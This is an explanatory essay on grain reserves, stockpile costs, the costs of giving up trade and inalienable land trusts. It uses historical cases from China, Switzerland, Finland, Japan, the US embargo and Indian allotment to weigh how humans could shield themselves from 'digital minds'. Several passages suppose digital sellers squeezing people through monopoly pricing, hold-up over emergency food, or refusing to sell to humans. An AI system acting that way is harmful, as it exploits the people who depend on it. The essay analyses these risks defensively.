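In 54 BCE the Chinese official Geng Shouchang had frontier granaries buy grain when it was cheap and sell it when it was expensive. Later dynasties built *ever-normal granaries* on the same principle. In the eighteenth century, local officials typically sold about 30 percent of the stored grain each spring, when prices were high, and bought it back after the harvest. By the 1790s the granaries officially held roughly 13 liters of grain per person, about two weeks' food. They declined in the nineteenth century as the government ran short of money.

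China's present reserves are much larger. Officials claim its wheat and rice stocks would last more than a year, according to *National grain reserves able to supply the state for over a year*, which puts the international safety threshold at 17 to 18 percent of annual consumption. The central government spent 102 billion yuan stockpiling grain, cooking oil and other materials in 2025, according to China's Ministry of Finance (2026). That is about 10 dollars per person.

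Outsiders don't know how much grain China has, so an OECD analysis, *China's grain reserves, price support and import policies*, ran its model with both a low and a high estimate. It projects that selling off temporary public stocks would sharply lower domestic prices for the first few years, before they partly recovered. Keeping the size of a reserve secret could help people facing a digital monopolist, because the monopolist wouldn't know how long they could refuse to buy. But it would also make it harder for the public to notice that the reserve was running low.

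### Switzerland and Finland

Switzerland stores two to four months' supply of basic foods, including grain, rice, sugar and cooking oil, and about four and a half months' supply of gasoline, diesel and heating oil. The whole system, which also covers medicines and fertilizer, cost 137.2 million francs in 2025, according to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Berichterstattung über die Aufsichtstätigkeit und die Garantiefonds der Pflichtlagerorganisationen* (2026). Food accounted for 61.4 million francs, or about 7 francs per resident. At that rate, keeping a year's supply of food would cost roughly 24 francs per person per year.

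About 280 private companies own the stocks, according to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Strategic stockpiling*. The companies keep the stocks fresh by regularly selling the goods through their normal channels and replacing them. If digital minds owned those companies, digital sellers in a dispute with people would be holding those people's emergency food.

The government can release the goods only in a severe nationwide shortage that private firms can't overcome. In a price squeeze, shops might be full of food that people couldn't afford, so this condition might never be met. The rule for an ever-normal granary would work better, since officials sell grain when the price rises.

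Finland had about nine months' worth of grain in 2023, up from six, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed* (2023). The agency bought the extra grain while prices were falling, and farmers would probably have exported most of it otherwise.

Finland pays for its stockpiles with a fee collected mainly on electricity. After inflation, the yearly revenue has fallen by almost half since the early 2000s and no longer covers the cost of stockpiling, according to the National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025). The government is raising the fee, which should bring in 92 million euros in 2027, or about 16 euros per person, up from 66 million in 2026, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding*.

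Norway abolished its grain reserve in 2005 and began a new one of 30,000 tonnes in 2024, according to Swissinfo's *Does your country have enough food reserves to withstand a crisis?* (2025). That would feed Norwegians for about eight days. If humans let their reserves run down while digital sellers charged low prices, they might later have to refill them at whatever price those sellers demanded.

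Monika Tothova, an economist at the FAO, told Swissinfo that grain reserves are usually meant to feed a small part of the population for a limited time, not to hold prices down. A seller that can outlast the stocks can still raise its price. The settlement that gave up farming had two years of stored food, which protected it only because it could rebuild its farms in that time.

### The cost of giving up trade

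An enclave doesn't need to trade to replace its stocks, but it gives up the benefits of buying things that others make more cheaply. Few countries have cut off nearly all trade, so there is little direct evidence of how much a country loses by doing so.

Japan allowed almost no foreign trade from 1639 to 1859. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, took the country's imports and exports from 1868 to 1875, adjusted them for economic growth, and valued them at Japanese prices from the early 1850s. The imports were worth more than the exports, and the difference shows that Japan would have gained at most 8 to 9 percent of its total output by trading earlier. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from woolen cloth and muskets, which Japan did not produce.

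The United States stopped most of its foreign trade from December 1807 to March 1809 to pressure Britain. Import prices rose by about a third, while the prices of exported crops fell by about a quarter. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, put the embargo's cost at about 5 percent of national income, with a range of 4.2 to 5.5 percent. Exports and shipping had made up about 13 percent of national income before the embargo.

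Neither estimate comes close to measuring what a modern enclave would lose. The American embargo lasted only 14 months, so people could get by on what they already had, and some imports still arrived. The upper limit for Japan covers only the gains from exchanging goods under existing technology. It leaves out the new methods and machines that trade later brought, which Bernhofen and Brown think probably mattered much more. Both countries also grew their own food, and with millions of people they could make more kinds of things than a small enclave could.

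The biggest drawback of an enclave could be falling behind. If the digital economy grew 20 percent a year and an enclave grew 2 percent, the ratio of the digital economy's size to the enclave's would increase about 26-fold over 20 years. People in the enclave could still eat, but they might go without medical treatments that were routine elsewhere.

They might also decide that self-sufficiency is not worth it. The US House of Representatives voted 82 to 45 for the embargo in 1807, but in February 1809 it voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. In New England, whose merchants depended on shipping, support fell from 19 votes to 1.

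### Seeds, fertilizer and medicine

Many places that seem to feed themselves depend on supplies from elsewhere. Swiss farms meet about half of the country's food needs, according to the Canton of Geneva's *Emergency provisions and national economic supplies*. To keep even those farms running, Switzerland stores a third of a year's nitrogen fertilizer, as well as animal feed and rapeseed for planting. It also stores fuel rods for two nuclear reactors.

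Some supplies are hard to stockpile because they are already scarce. At the end of 2025 Switzerland had stockpiled 58 kilograms of general-purpose immunoglobulins, compared with a target of 375. These are antibodies from donated blood that treat immune disorders. The government had suspended the storage requirement for a year because companies couldn't get enough of them.

North Korea made self-reliance its official policy, but its farms depended on cheap Soviet supplies for their fuel and fertilizer. Harvests fell after those supplies stopped around 1990. Floods in 1995 made the shortage worse, and hundreds of thousands of people died in the famine that followed. Bad farming policies and the government's control of food also contributed.

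An enclave could prepare by storing years' worth of medicine and spare parts and choosing simpler equipment. Farmers can save seed from wheat and beans, but seed saved from hybrid corn gives a poorer and less uniform crop, so they normally buy new corn seed every year. An enclave that grew no hybrids would need more land.

### The allotment of reservations

Before 1887, most American Indian tribes owned their reservations in common, so members could not sell pieces of them. That year, the General Allotment Act let the US president divide reservations into individual farms, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government held each farm in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. The government also opened much of the remaining "surplus" land to settlers.

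In 1906 Congress let officials end the trust early for owners they considered competent, and officials sometimes did so without the owner's consent. The owner could then sell or mortgage the land but also had to pay property tax on it. Many owners sold cheaply or lost their land because of debts and unpaid taxes.

Tribes and their members held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. Roughly 60 million of the lost acres were surplus land that the government took from the tribes, and about 27 million were farms that individual owners had sold or lost. Making land saleable therefore caused heavy losses, though smaller than those caused by the government's power to take tribal land.

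A ban on sales lasts only as long as lawmakers respect it. An 1867 treaty required three-quarters of the adult men of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache to approve any sale of their shared reservation. Congress opened the reservation to settlers without that approval, and in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty. A digital majority could likewise override a ban on selling land in a human enclave.

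### Land that owners cannot sell

An *inalienable trust* owns land permanently for a group and can't sell it. Members can use the land or share what it produces, but they can't turn their share into cash. With individual title, each owner can sell the land, mortgage it, or leave it to anyone.

Under a ban on sales, someone who wants to move away or start a business can't raise money from the land. At a rent of 500,000 dollars per hectare, each person in the enclave would forgo 51,500 dollars a year by farming the land instead of leasing it. The pressure to end the trust would grow as digital minds bid more, and one generation could sell land that the next would need.

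Trust land can also be less productive. Terry Anderson and Dean Lueck (1992) estimated that on American reservations, tribal trust land produced 85 to 90 percent less farm output per acre than privately owned land, and trust land that belonged to individuals produced 30 to 40 percent less. Unmeasured differences in land quality may explain part of these gaps.

When individuals own land they cannot sell, each generation of heirs divides it further. By the 1980s one 40-acre tract in the Dakotas had 439 owners, a third of whom received less than 5 cents a year in rent. Each year the government spent more than twice the land's value on managing it. An enclave could avoid this by giving every living member an equal, non-inheritable right to food and heat.

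Alaska's Native corporations are a compromise. In 1971 Congress gave Alaska Natives about 44 million acres and nearly a billion dollars through corporations they owned. Shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years, and in 1987 Congress extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. The ban keeps the corporations under Native ownership, but they can still lease or sell their land. A trust meant to feed people would also need to limit how much farmland its managers could sell or lease long-term.

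Taxes could force owners to sell land they wanted to keep. A hectare that earns 500,000 dollars a year is worth 10 million dollars at a discount rate of 5 percent. A 1 percent property tax would cost each person in the enclave about 10,300 dollars a year, more than five times the cost of their food and heat. An enclave that used all its land to supply itself would have no income to pay this tax, so it would need an exemption or permission to lease out a few fields.

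### Matching reserves to squeezes

| What humans hold | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Hold-up, by giving people time to find or build another supply | The stocks run out first |
| Owned production | Monopoly pricing, by capping the price at the cost of self-supply | It can't supply everyone, or owners stop maintaining it |
| Owned land | Rising land costs, by paying people the higher rents | Owners sell it, or a government taxes or takes it |

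A human-owned farm on rented land would still have to match a solar company's bid for the land, and landowners without a farm or a store of food could still face hold-up. Food stocks are cheap enough to keep even while digital sellers charge low prices. A full enclave costs far more, but it would also protect people if digital minds stopped selling to humans at any price.
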